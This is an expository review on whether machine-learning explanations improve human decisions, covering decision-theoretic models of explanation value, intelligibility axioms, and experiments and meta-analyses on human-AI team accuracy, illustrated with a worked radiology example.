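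A second number, γ, measures robustness. It compares how much worse the target does on altered data than on ordinary data, before and after it receives the information. When one neural network learned from another's outputs, it made 27 per cent more errors on ordinary images of handwritten digits (δ = 1.27), but the extra errors caused by deliberate distortions fell by a fifth (γ = 0.8). The formula gave this case a score for interpretability even though no person took part. A hospital could use γ to check whether an explanation still helps on films from another scanner.

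### A coarse message to a doctor with her own evidence

Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018), in *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, argue that what matters is the accuracy of the whole system, including the human who decides. This is their reply to people who say that only the model's accuracy matters. They model the whole system using the theory of sensor networks, in which one sensor sends a short message to another, which adds its own observation and decides.

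Suppose a patient is either healthy or diseased. The machine observes some evidence X₁ and the doctor observes other evidence X₂. The two are conditionally independent, which means that among patients in the same state of health, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The machine calculates how much more likely its evidence would be if the patient were diseased than if the patient were healthy. It sorts this ratio into one of k levels and sends the doctor only the level, which she combines optimally with her own evidence. Varshney and colleagues use k = 2 to represent a black box, which can only give a yes-or-no answer, and k greater than 2 to represent an interpretable model. They reason that a decision tree or a set of rules also divides cases into several groups.

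In a small example, 500 of 1,000 patients are healthy and 500 are diseased. The machine's evidence is low, middle or high, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a healthy patient and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for a diseased one. The doctor independently sees a sign, either clear or suspicious, that is right 70 per cent of the time. The three levels of evidence and two signs divide the patients into six groups.

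| Machine's evidence | Doctor's sign | Healthy | Diseased | Best diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | clear | 210 | 15 | healthy |
| low | suspicious | 90 | 35 | healthy |
| middle | clear | 105 | 45 | healthy |
| middle | suspicious | 45 | 105 | diseased |
| high | clear | 35 | 90 | diseased |
| high | suspicious | 15 | 210 | diseased |

On its own, the machine diagnoses 75 per cent of patients correctly. It gets 300 healthy patients right when its evidence is low, 300 diseased patients right when it is high, and half of the 300 in the middle. If it reports all three levels, the doctor can make the best diagnosis in every row by following the machine when its evidence is low or high and her own sign when it is in the middle. That gives 810 correct diagnoses, or 81 per cent.

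Suppose the machine instead reports only "healthy" for low evidence and "diseased" for middle or high. The doctor can no longer tell middle evidence from high. When the verdict is "diseased" but her own sign is clear, the group contains 140 healthy and 135 diseased patients. Her best option is to call them all healthy, which is right 140 times. With three levels, she would have split this group and been right 105 + 90 = 195 times. The team therefore gets 55 fewer patients right, which lowers its accuracy from 81 per cent to 75.5 per cent. Both results are complementary performance, meaning that the team beats both the doctor alone and the machine alone, but with only the verdict the margin is half a percentage point.

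The general theorem concerns a quantity called Chernoff information, which measures how easily one can tell two states apart from a message. If pⱼ and qⱼ are the probabilities of level j for a healthy and a diseased patient, it is

C = −log min Σⱼ pⱼ^(1−λ) qⱼ^λ,

where the minimum is over values of λ between 0 and 1. The sum measures overlap. It equals 1 if every level is as likely in one state as in the other, which makes C zero, and it shrinks as the states produce different messages. Varshney and colleagues prove that more levels give a larger C.

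The idea of the proof is that splitting a level can only reduce the overlap. Take λ = ½ in the example. The verdict "diseased" has probability 0.4 for healthy patients and 0.9 for diseased ones, so it contributes √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6 to the sum. Splitting it into middle and high replaces the 0.6 with √(0.3 × 0.3) + √(0.1 × 0.6), or about 0.545. A standard inequality guarantees such a drop for every λ between 0 and 1, as long as the two parts point towards disease with different strength. Because the doctor's evidence is independent, it multiplies the sum by a factor that doesn't depend on the number of levels, and the advantage of the finer message survives. (Varshney and colleagues simply add the machine's and the doctor's Chernoff informations. That is exact only when the same λ minimises both sums, but comparing the messages at each λ leads to the same conclusion.)

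From this they conclude that a team with a black box has a larger probability of error than a team with an interpretable model. This conclusion needs care because Chernoff information describes a rate. *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (Park and Lee, 2026) restates the classical result that the lowest achievable probability of error falls exponentially as independent observations accumulate, with Chernoff information as the exponent. In the example, with the doctor's sign included, C is about 0.32 for three levels and 0.26 for the verdict. If the team had many independent films of the same patient, each further film would cut the probability of error by about 28 per cent with three levels and 23 per cent with the verdict.

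For a single film, the finer message may bring no gain at all. Whether it does depends on the doctor:

| Doctor's sign is right | Doctor alone | With the bare verdict | With three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% of the time | 70% | 75.5% | 81% |
| 95% of the time | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Knowing that the machine is unsure doesn't help a doctor whose own sign is no better than a coin toss, because she has nothing better to use instead. (The finer message starts to help her at the third independent film of the same patient, with 87.75 per cent against 83.25.) A doctor who is right 95 per cent of the time should follow her own sign whatever the machine reports. The machine and its messages are the same in all three rows, but the separate middle level adds 5.5 points for one doctor and nothing for the other two.

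An extra level still cannot hurt an ideal doctor in any single decision, because she can always merge two levels in her head. This is true even without independence, which Varshney and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. They conjecture that their main conclusion would survive without it, but the gain can disappear. Suppose the doctor judges by the same shadow as the machine, and finds 10 per cent of low films, half of middle films and 90 per cent of high films suspicious, regardless of the patient's true state. She is still right 70 per cent of the time on her own, but her sign now adds nothing to the machine's evidence, and the team is right 75 per cent of the time with either message.

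### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, seem to arrive at the opposite result. They also treat an explanation as a signal and value it by the decisions it improves. Their yardstick is an ideal reasoner who knows how often each signal occurs with each state of the world, updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. If u(a, s) is the utility of action a in state s, her expected score with a signal V is

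R(V) = E[ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V ) ].

Without any signal, she can only choose the action that is best on average, and her score is R(∅). If a correct diagnosis is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, R(∅) in the example is 0.5, because half the patients have the disease.

Guo and colleagues use this to define three values. X stands for all the features of the case that are relevant to the decision, and A stands for the decisions people make without the explanation.

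| Value of explanation | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(∅) | 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(A) | 0.81 − 0.755 = 0.055 |
| Behavioural | average score of real people with the explanation, minus their average score without it | only a trial can show |

The middle row assumes that the doctor already has the bare verdict and uses it perfectly. R(A) is the score an ideal reasoner would get from seeing only the doctor's decisions, so it corrects for habits such as calling too many patients diseased. If a trial with real doctors found that the three-level report raised their score from 75.5 to 78 per cent, the behavioural value would be 0.025. An evaluator could add that this is a little under half of the available gain, which can't be worked out from a raw score alone.

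The theoretic value does not depend on any particular explanation, which Guo and colleagues regard as an advantage. If even a perfect reader of the films would gain little by telling one patient from another, an explanation can add little to performance, and researchers can find this out before they recruit any doctors.

Their Proposition 1 concerns an explanation Z that software computes from the features X and the machine's prediction Ŷ:

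R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

An ideal reasoner who already has the features X and the prediction Ŷ gains nothing from the explanation Z. The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Under this theorem, if someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the true state, the derived signal cannot be worth more than the original for any decision. Someone with X and Ŷ can compute Z, and someone with all three can ignore Z, so X and Ŷ are worth the same with or without Z. By the same reasoning, if X contains everything the machine used, the prediction adds nothing either. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers an explanation assumes that its recipients are not ideal reasoners.

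Varshney and colleagues prove that a richer message helps, and Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation cannot help. Both are right because they make different assumptions about what the human can see, and a message can leave out information from its source but cannot add any. An ideal doctor who sees the machine's evidence directly, as well as her own sign, can find the right row of the six without any message, and she scores 81 per cent. If the machine also reports the level, she still scores 81 per cent, as Proposition 1 implies. The doctor in the sensor model has access to the machine's evidence only through the message, so a coarser message lowers her score by 5.5 points.

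A real doctor is somewhere between these two. She has the same film as the classifier, but she cannot extract from the pixels what the classifier extracts. Guo and colleagues describe several ways to fall short of the ideal. A "misinformed" agent receives only a noisy version of the features, and an explanation can help her if it is easier to infer the disease from the explanation than from the film. If the noise hides all of the machine's evidence, she is in the same position as the doctor in the sensor model. A "misoptimizing" agent knows the odds but chooses erratically, and an explanation may help her estimate how likely the prediction is to be right and decide how much to rely on it. An "uninformed" agent knows nothing about how films or predictions relate to disease, so she cannot reason from a heatmap. An explanation can help her only if it itself contains information about the patient's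 state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

The value of an explanation also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a missed disease is five times as bad as a false alarm. If the machine reports three levels of evidence, the ideal doctor now calls a patient healthy only if the machine's evidence is low and her own sign is clear. She would make the same decisions with only the machine's verdict, so showing the middle level separately, which adds 5.5 points when both errors are equally bad, now adds nothing. When nobody can settle how bad each error is, Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the explanation's lowest value over a family of scoring rules.

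Guo and colleagues tested this on hospital records with chest X-rays. They used blood tests to decide which patients had heart trouble, and imagined a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that found disease scored 1, a needless one 0, and no biopsy 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any signal. They also calculated how much an ideal reasoner would gain from an explanation alone, without the film. The gain was larger from the most similar earlier cases than from feature attributions, but far below 0.12 for both. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the film, and an explanation would have to help the doctor read it. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the human decisions captured almost none of the available information. But those decisions came from a rule the researchers applied to radiology reports,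 so the result is weak evidence about real doctors.

R(X) is hard to estimate from a set of past films. Every film is unique, so an ideal reasoner could memorise the right answer for each one and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar films and calculate the benchmark for the groups. They acknowledge that a doctor who sees the original films may then beat the supposed upper limit, so they advise showing trial participants the grouped version instead. That makes the results comparable with the benchmark, but it also makes the trial less like the task doctors actually do.

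Doctors may also know things that are missing from the data, perhaps because they have met the patient. Guo and colleagues test for this by giving the ideal reasoner the human's unaided decisions along with the machine's features. In the worked example, the limit would be 75 per cent with the machine's evidence alone and 81 per cent with the doctor's decisions added, which would show that she had evidence of her own. Guo and colleagues have also applied their three values to earlier experiments with people and to a simulated audit of language models.

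### When a confidence level counts as an explanation

In the worked example, a one-word report, "middle", raises the team from 75.5 to 81 per cent. The doctor learns from it that the machine is unsure, but not which part of the lung the machine relied on, or why. A deep network that nobody can interpret could produce the same report by sorting its score into three bands.

Varshney and colleagues admit that their model does not distinguish a black box that reports a rounded score from a classifier that a human can understand. They also say that more levels do not mean more interpretability, since people can only take in so much, and claim only that three or more levels is "an interpretable regime". Their theorem supports richer communication between machine and human, and an explanation is only one way to provide it.

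Under their assumptions, no other kind of explanation can help. If the machine's evidence and the doctor's are independent given the patient's state, an ideal doctor only needs to know how strongly the machine's evidence favours disease. A perfectly accurate confidence score gives her that, so a heatmap would add nothing. A heatmap can help only if it interacts with what she knows. For instance, she may recognise that the red region is a flaw in the film and discount a score of 0.90 that she would otherwise have trusted. This is another reason to test a heatmap against the score alone.

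The theorem also does not address the dispute that prompted it. Defenders of black boxes often say that an interpretable model must be less accurate. Varshney and colleagues assume unlimited data, which makes the two kinds of model equally accurate, and they concede that this need not hold when the training data are finite. If the interpretable model's evidence were weaker, the team might lose more from that weakness than it gained from the finer message.

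*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that beyond a certain threshold, combining the judgements of people and machines by confidence cannot produce complementary performance, and that this threshold drops as the number of possible answers grows. The result applies equally to two humans, so it is about pooling opinions rather than understanding a machine.

### Signs of intelligibility in both directions

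Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, keep performance as one sign of intelligibility among several, and apply it to the machine as well as the human. They propose four rules, which they call intelligibility axioms:

- If the machine uses a human's knowledge of the field to improve its performance, that knowledge is intelligible to the machine.
- If the machine refutes a human's explanation, the explanation is intelligible to the machine.
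- If the human refutes the machine's explanation, the explanation is intelligible to the human.
- If the human uses the machine's explanation to improve performance, the explanation is intelligible to the human.

Under each rule, an improvement is enough to infer that the explanation was intelligible, but a lack of improvement doesn't show that it was unintelligible, because the doctor may have understood it and already known everything in it. This avoids a weakness of δ, which gives a score of 1 both to an explanation that nobody could follow and to one that everybody understood but didn't need. On this account, intelligibility is a relation between a provider, a piece of information and a recipient. For example, in an early study of toxic chemicals, the same extra knowledge in the same form improved one learning program and made another worse.

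Refuting an explanation is evidence that it was intelligible, because a person normally has to understand an explanation to say what is wrong with it. Srinvasan and colleagues illustrate this with a tool that looked for Covid-19 in chest X-rays. In one case the tool listed its reasons for ruling out the disease, and a senior radiologist objected that they left out a cloudy area in the right upper lung that was consistent with Covid. He refuted 13 of 30 explanations as incomplete or incorrect. The axiom implies that those 13 were intelligible, but it implies nothing about the 17 he accepted. Four of the 13 accompanied diagnoses that he thought were correct, so a score based only on final diagnoses would have missed his objections to them. A second radiologist refuted different explanations.

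However, the refutation rule is easy to satisfy. For Srinivasan and colleagues, a refutation requires at least that the human classifies the explanation as incomplete or incorrect, so a doctor in a hurry who marked every heatmap "incorrect" would make them all count as intelligible. The performance rule would also count the vendor's false red patches as intelligible, but this is less of a problem because the doctor understood what the patches suggested, and the axioms do not require an explanation to be true.

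One example is PEIRS, a tool from the early 1990s that helped a pathologist interpret laboratory results. Whenever the pathologist refuted an explanation, the tool's rules changed, and it accumulated some 2,000 rules over about four years of routine use. It could never infer anything that the pathologist had not taught it, so its explanations could not, in principle, satisfy the human performance rule, although they could still spare a tired pathologist some mistakes. The tool was useful, and the pathologist's corrections showed that it was also intelligible.

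In *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) fill the gap over accepted explanations by adding confirmation as a further sign in each direction, which brings the number of axioms to six. They also turn the idea into a protocol in which human and machine exchange predictions with explanations and label each reply. A participant ratifies if it agrees with both the prediction and the explanation, revises its own view or refutes the other's if it disagrees with only one, and rejects if it disagrees with both. A session is intelligible to a participant who ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects, regardless of any score on the task.

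Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, tried the protocol with a 2024 language model on 20 chest X-rays. Nineteen sessions were intelligible in both directions. They called a session "ultra-strong" for a participant who only ratified or revised, and revised at least once. This is a looser test than Michie's, which required the person to perform better. Fifteen sessions were ultra-strong for the machine and none for the human, but the "human" was a fixed database of radiologists' diagnoses and reports, which could not revise anything. Two real chemists, who could revise their views, took part in separate sessions on how to synthesise drug molecules, and again no session was ultra-strong for the human.

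In the X-ray sessions, the language model could revise its answer only if the revision improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. Mestha and colleagues dropped this check in the sessions with the chemists. They report that a chemist's reply could then count as intelligible to the model, by the protocol's definition, even if the model's performance did not improve. They call this paradoxical, but the axioms allow it because they treat better performance as a sign of intelligibility, not a requirement for it.

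## Do explanations improve what people and machines achieve together?

### Five scores and four comparisons

To measure how much an explanation helped, we need to know how well people would have done without it. A hospital that wants to test its heatmap needs five accuracy scores on comparable films: the doctor alone, the classifier alone, the doctor with the classifier's output, the doctor with the output and the heatmap, and the doctor with the output and a placebo heatmap, whose red patches are placed at random. In the earlier example, the doctor diagnosed 80 films out of 100 correctly on her own, 88 with the output, and 89 with the output and the heatmap. Suppose the classifier alone gets 90 right, and the doctor also gets 89 right with the output and the placebo heatmap.

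| Comparison | What it isolates | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor with score, against doctor alone | the benefit of the machine's output | 88 − 80 = 8 |
| Score and heatmap, against score | the benefit of adding an explanation, whatever the cause | 89 − 88 = 1 |
| Real heatmap, against random heatmap | the benefit of the information in the heatmap | 89 − 89 = 0 |
| Score and heatmap, against the better of doctor and classifier alone | complementary performance | 89 − 90 = −1 |

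The heatmap and the random patches each add one correct diagnosis here, so the gain doesn't come from anything the heatmap reveals about the classifier. Perhaps any red patch makes the doctor look at the film for longer, or makes her trust the score more. The last row shows that letting the classifier decide alone would be better if correct diagnoses were all the hospital cared about.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment in which one group saw an AI's prediction without an explanation. People decided more accurately when they saw the prediction, and adding an explanation made no significant difference. The researchers point out that without this group, they could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

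The comparison group should also see the classifier's confidence, since a black box can report that too. It also helps to score doctors separately on the films the classifier reads correctly and those it misreads. An explanation that simply makes doctors accept the output more often will raise their score when the classifier is right and lower it when it is wrong. Their average score may then hardly change, even though overreliance (accepting the output when it is wrong) has become more common.

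### When people and machine are about equally good

Explanations can look successful when the machine is much better than the people. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed eight earlier studies in which teams with explanations did better than people alone, but no better than the machine alone. In one of them, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent with the machine's help, while the machine alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time.

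Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the machine was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks. In two, workers judged whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam.

| Task | Questions per person | Machine alone | People alone, in pilot studies |
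|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 84% | 87% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 84% | 85% |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 65% | 67% |

One group worked alone. A second group saw the machine's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations. Some saw one for the recommended answer only, some saw them for the two most likely answers, and some saw an "adaptive" version that included the second answer only when the machine's confidence was low. For the reviews, the explanations were feature attributions that highlighted the most influential words, though some participants instead saw phrases that a researcher had picked by hand. For the LSAT questions, a researcher wrote short arguments based on an exam preparation book. Each condition had about 100 people, who learned after each question whether they had been right and earned more for correct answers.

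On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time in the main experiment. When they saw the machine's recommendation and its confidence, they reached 89 per cent, better than the machine's 84. When they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, they reached 88 per cent, which was not significantly different (p = 0.24). On all three tasks, every kind of team did better than either people or the machine alone, and no explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing the confidence score. The hand-picked phrases did no better than the automatic highlights, so the quality of the software that produced the highlights was probably not the main obstacle.

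On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out. The machine judged 42 of the 50 beer reviews correctly. If an explanation leads someone to accept one more of the 42 correct recommendations and one more of the 8 wrong ones, her total score doesn't change. But she catches fewer of the machine's errors, and catching them is the main reason to have a person check its answers.

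The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy by 5 per cent on the questions that the machine got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on the machine less. As intended, the adaptive explanations made people less likely to agree with the machine when its confidence was low, but the change was too small to improve the team's accuracy.

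Participants still liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw adaptive explanations with hand-picked phrases found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the confidence score. The hand-picked explanations would therefore have ranked higher on user satisfaction than the confidence score alone, although they did not lead to significantly better decisions.

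The experiment had no placebo group, but there was no overall gain that a placebo effect could explain. A more serious limitation is that accuracy was the only measure of performance. Roughly three in ten of the participants who mentioned using the explanations on the review tasks said that the highlights helped them read faster, so explanations might have shown a benefit if the score had included time. The participants were also not experts, and their answers did not affect anyone's health.

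### Why random highlights helped

Guo and colleagues reanalysed these review tasks together with a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They calculated each explanation's behavioural value, meaning how much it changed people's accuracy.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | heatmap of influential words | +10 (7 to 13) |
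| Deceptive hotel reviews | two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | heatmap of random words | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Sentiment of book reviews | four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | four kinds | −2 to 0 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how much people could still learn. People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the accuracy that an ideal reasoner could gain from the text. The real heatmaps and the similar reviews contained some of the missing information, enough to provide roughly 26 to 39 per cent of the remaining gain. But most people can tell whether a beer review is positive, and the explanations for that task contained almost no information about the right answer that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues say their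 method would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the study. They recommend a pilot without explanations, so that researchers can choose explanations that supply the information people lack.

This account is plausible for the real heatmaps and the similar reviews, but it doesn't explain why random highlights helped. Ten words picked at random from a review carry no information about the machine's reasons, and they are already in the text.

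One possible cause is that any highlighting makes people accept the machine's verdict more often. Suppose someone accepts the verdict in some cases, whether or not it is right, and judges the rest herself. Each extra case she leaves to the machine then raises her expected number of correct answers by the difference between the machine's accuracy and her own. For fake hotel reviews, Bansal and colleagues put those accuracies at 87 and 51 per cent, a difference of 36 points. If she accepts the verdict in another 20 cases out of 100, she can expect about 7 more correct answers, which happens to match the gain from random heatmaps. For beer reviews, where the machine was right 84 per cent of the time and people 82 per cent, the same change would add less than half a correct answer. The same increase in trust could therefore make an explanation look successful in one experiment and useless in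 the other. The averages cannot show whether this happened, but it fits Bansal and colleagues' observation that people accepted more recommendations, even wrong ones.

The real heatmap beat the random one by 3 points, so the best estimate of what its information contributed is 3 points, not the full 10. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the intervals for the two heatmaps overlap widely. Without the random heatmaps, the hotel experiment would have looked like strong evidence that people benefit from learning which words a machine relied on.

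### Averages over many experiments

Results vary so much between experiments that several groups have pooled them. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) covered 44 studies from nine papers, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023). It found that explainable AI improved people's performance, but that explanations had no effect compared with showing people only the AI's predictions. The predictions alone may therefore produce the benefit.

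*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a larger meta-analysis of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. One experiment can produce several effect sizes if it tests several kinds of help or measures performance in several ways. Guo and colleagues mistakenly cite 370 as the number of studies.

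Vaccaro and colleagues measured each effect with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two partners was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made little difference to either result:

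| Experiments | Effect sizes | Team against human alone (95% interval) | Team against the better partner alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on who does which part of the task. The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the rows compare sets of experiments that may also differ in their tasks, machines and participants. To be included, an experiment had to report scores for the human alone, the machine alone and the team, but it didn't need a group that saw the machine's output without an explanation. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, a real benefit could fail to show up in the averages.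 The results also varied far more than chance would produce, so an average difference near zero is compatible with individual successes such as the one reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024).

Which partner was better mattered much more. When people were better than the machine, the team beat both (g = 0.46), and when the machine was better, the team fell short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks on which the machine was right 73 per cent of the time. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the team 90 per cent. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the team 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. A good explanation ought to help less skilled people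 do the same, but the averages show no sign that explanations have usually done so.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and offered a more hopeful interpretation. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were correct, so participants couldn't learn when the machine's explanations were a good guide. With explanations but no feedback, human–AI teams did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). With both, they did better than that partner (g = 0.30), although the interval was −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate was based on only 24 effect sizes. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

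If this is right, the usual experiment underestimates how much explanations can help a doctor who follows up her patients. But none of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave feedback to some participants and not others, and Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their result is only a correlation. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is another reason for caution. They gave feedback after every question, and their teams achieved complementary performance whether or not they had explanations.

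Most of this evidence predates the wide use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find, read and code the papers. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Overall, as before, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison.

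This time, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). One reason might be that a language model's written explanations can contain facts and arguments relevant to the question, whereas a heatmap only marks parts of the input. If so, people may learn something about the task from the text, even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. But this result also comes from comparing different experiments, and the gains over people alone include the benefit of the model's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and describe the analysis as exploratory. The result is a good reason to run controlled trials of language-model explanations, with a group that sees only the answer.

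### Doctors who can correct the machine's reasons

People can do more with a concept bottleneck model than with a heatmap. The model is a neural network that first estimates whether certain named features are present, such as "plaque" or "scale" in a picture of a skin condition, and then calculates its answer from those estimates. A doctor who thinks an estimate is wrong can change it with a slider and see whether the diagnosis changes. In earlier automated tests, the model became more accurate when a program replaced its wrong estimates with the right ones.

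Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested whether people could achieve the same. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each decided whether ten images showed a melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. The model was right about 70 per cent of the images, and the doctors who used it were right 78.3 per cent of the time. Doctors who adjusted the estimates did about as well as those who never did (78.6 against 78.0 per cent). Doctors who also saw heatmaps were right more often than those who did not (81.7 against 75.0 per cent), but with so few doctors this could well be chance (p = 0.09).

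Every doctor saw the concept estimates, so the experiment cannot show whether the estimates helped or whether the doctors would have been right 78 per cent of the time without them. The benefit found in the automated test also did not appear when doctors made the corrections. Their changes mostly made the list of features more accurate, but they did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate, and often made them worse. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the doctors weighted the features differently.

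The doctors agreed with the model on 81.8 per cent of the images where they left the estimates alone, but with its original diagnosis on only 65.6 per cent of those where they changed any. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that making changes helped doctors avoid trusting the model more than it deserved. But the doctors chose when to make changes, and they may have done so mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis, in which case the disagreement led to the changes.

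Furby and colleagues also asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play blackjack with advice from a model. In this study, some participants saw only the recommended move, so the results show the effect of adding the concepts. One version of the model recommended the best move on 98.9 per cent of test hands, and the other on 81.3 per cent.

| What the player saw | Best moves with the accurate model | Best moves with the inaccurate model |
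|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Recommended move and concept estimates | 91.0% | 81.4% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons in which explanations improved decisions, but the evidence is fragile. The p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks only for an improvement. A test for a difference in either direction would probably have missed the usual 0.05 threshold. Players who could also adjust the estimates should have done at least as well as those who could only read them, but with the accurate model they made the best move only 83.8 to 86.6 per cent of the time. The team with the accurate model also did much worse than the model did alone on the test hands.

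### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

The blackjack concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card, which a player can check at a glance, but a doctor can't check a pneumonia heatmap that way. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the experiment with Bansal, think this difference explains why explanations so rarely lead to complementary performance. Their paper *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), as Guo and colleagues summarise it, argues that explanations help with decisions only if they let people verify the machine's recommendation.

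If a machine reports that 8,051 is not a prime number, most people would need some time to check this by hand. If it adds "because 83 × 97 = 8,051", anyone can do the multiplication and either confirm the answer or see that the explanation is wrong. A heatmap shows the doctor which region raised the score, but it doesn't give her a similar way to check the answer. She still has to do her original task of working out whether the patient has pneumonia.

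Fok and Weld's view fits the results for the LSAT questions. A researcher had written a supporting argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, so a plausible argument could not show that the recommended answer was correct. The view also fits participants' comments about their own behaviour. Bansal and colleagues analysed several hundred, and only 17 people mentioned using an explanation to check the machine's reasoning.

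Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can help without letting anyone verify the answer. They argue that verifiability and usefulness go together only when the explanation itself reveals the right answer, and that focusing on verifiability ignores what people can learn from how explanations, predictions and cases vary together. Suppose the doctor has noticed that the classifier is often wrong when the red region lies outside the lungs. When she sees such a heatmap, she still doesn't know whether the patient has pneumonia, but she has good reason to trust her own reading over the score. Even a statement that is the same for every film, such as a warning that the classifier is unreliable, can be useful if it makes her rely on information that the classifier lacks.

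Their reanalysis also suggests that revealing the answer is not enough to make people much more accurate. For the book reviews, an ideal reasoner who saw only the words highlighted for the recommended answer could have achieved about half the accuracy gain available from the whole text. People's accuracy rose by only one point because they could read the review themselves.

Much of this dispute depends on what counts as verifying. If it means establishing that the answer is correct, as with the multiplication, Guo and colleagues are right that an explanation can be useful without allowing it. If it includes finding any evidence for or against the particular answer, the doctor who distrusts the misplaced red region has verified something, and the two positions are close. But Guo and colleagues mostly show what explanations could do for someone who had learned the relevant patterns. The beer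 reviewers had confidence scores, highlighted words and immediate feedback, and still accepted more wrong recommendations when they saw an explanation. It is therefore safer to design explanations that people can check. Checking also has to take less effort than solving the problem unaided. Bansal and colleagues suspect that hardly anyone used the LSAT arguments to check the machine because doing so didn't save effort.

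## Does the same explanation help some people and tasks and harm others?

An average gain near zero can mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help some people and harm others. The difference matters for the view that explainability is a property of the machine. If that view is right, a manufacturer should be able to score each explanation once, and the explanation with the higher score should be better for every reader, though some may gain more than others.

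Suppose a hospital tries two kinds of explanation on experienced doctors and medical students and counts how many more films out of 100 each group diagnoses correctly.

| Explanation | Experienced doctors | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | +6 | +1 |
| Similar earlier X-rays | +1 | +6 |

No single score can rank the two explanations correctly for both groups. Each has an average gain of 3.5, so a hospital that looked only at averages would think them equally good. If the students had gained 3 from the heatmap and nothing from the similar X-rays, the ranking would have been the same in both groups, and one score would have been enough to choose between the explanations. Showing no explanation is also an option, so the ranking also reverses when an explanation helps one group and harms another.

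Chance alone will change the ranking of explanations that are about equally good, and a significant effect in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. A reversal counts against the view that explainability is a property of the system only if buyers are supposed to be able to use an explainability score to predict what will help. Someone who uses "explainability" to mean only faithfulness can accept any number of reversals.

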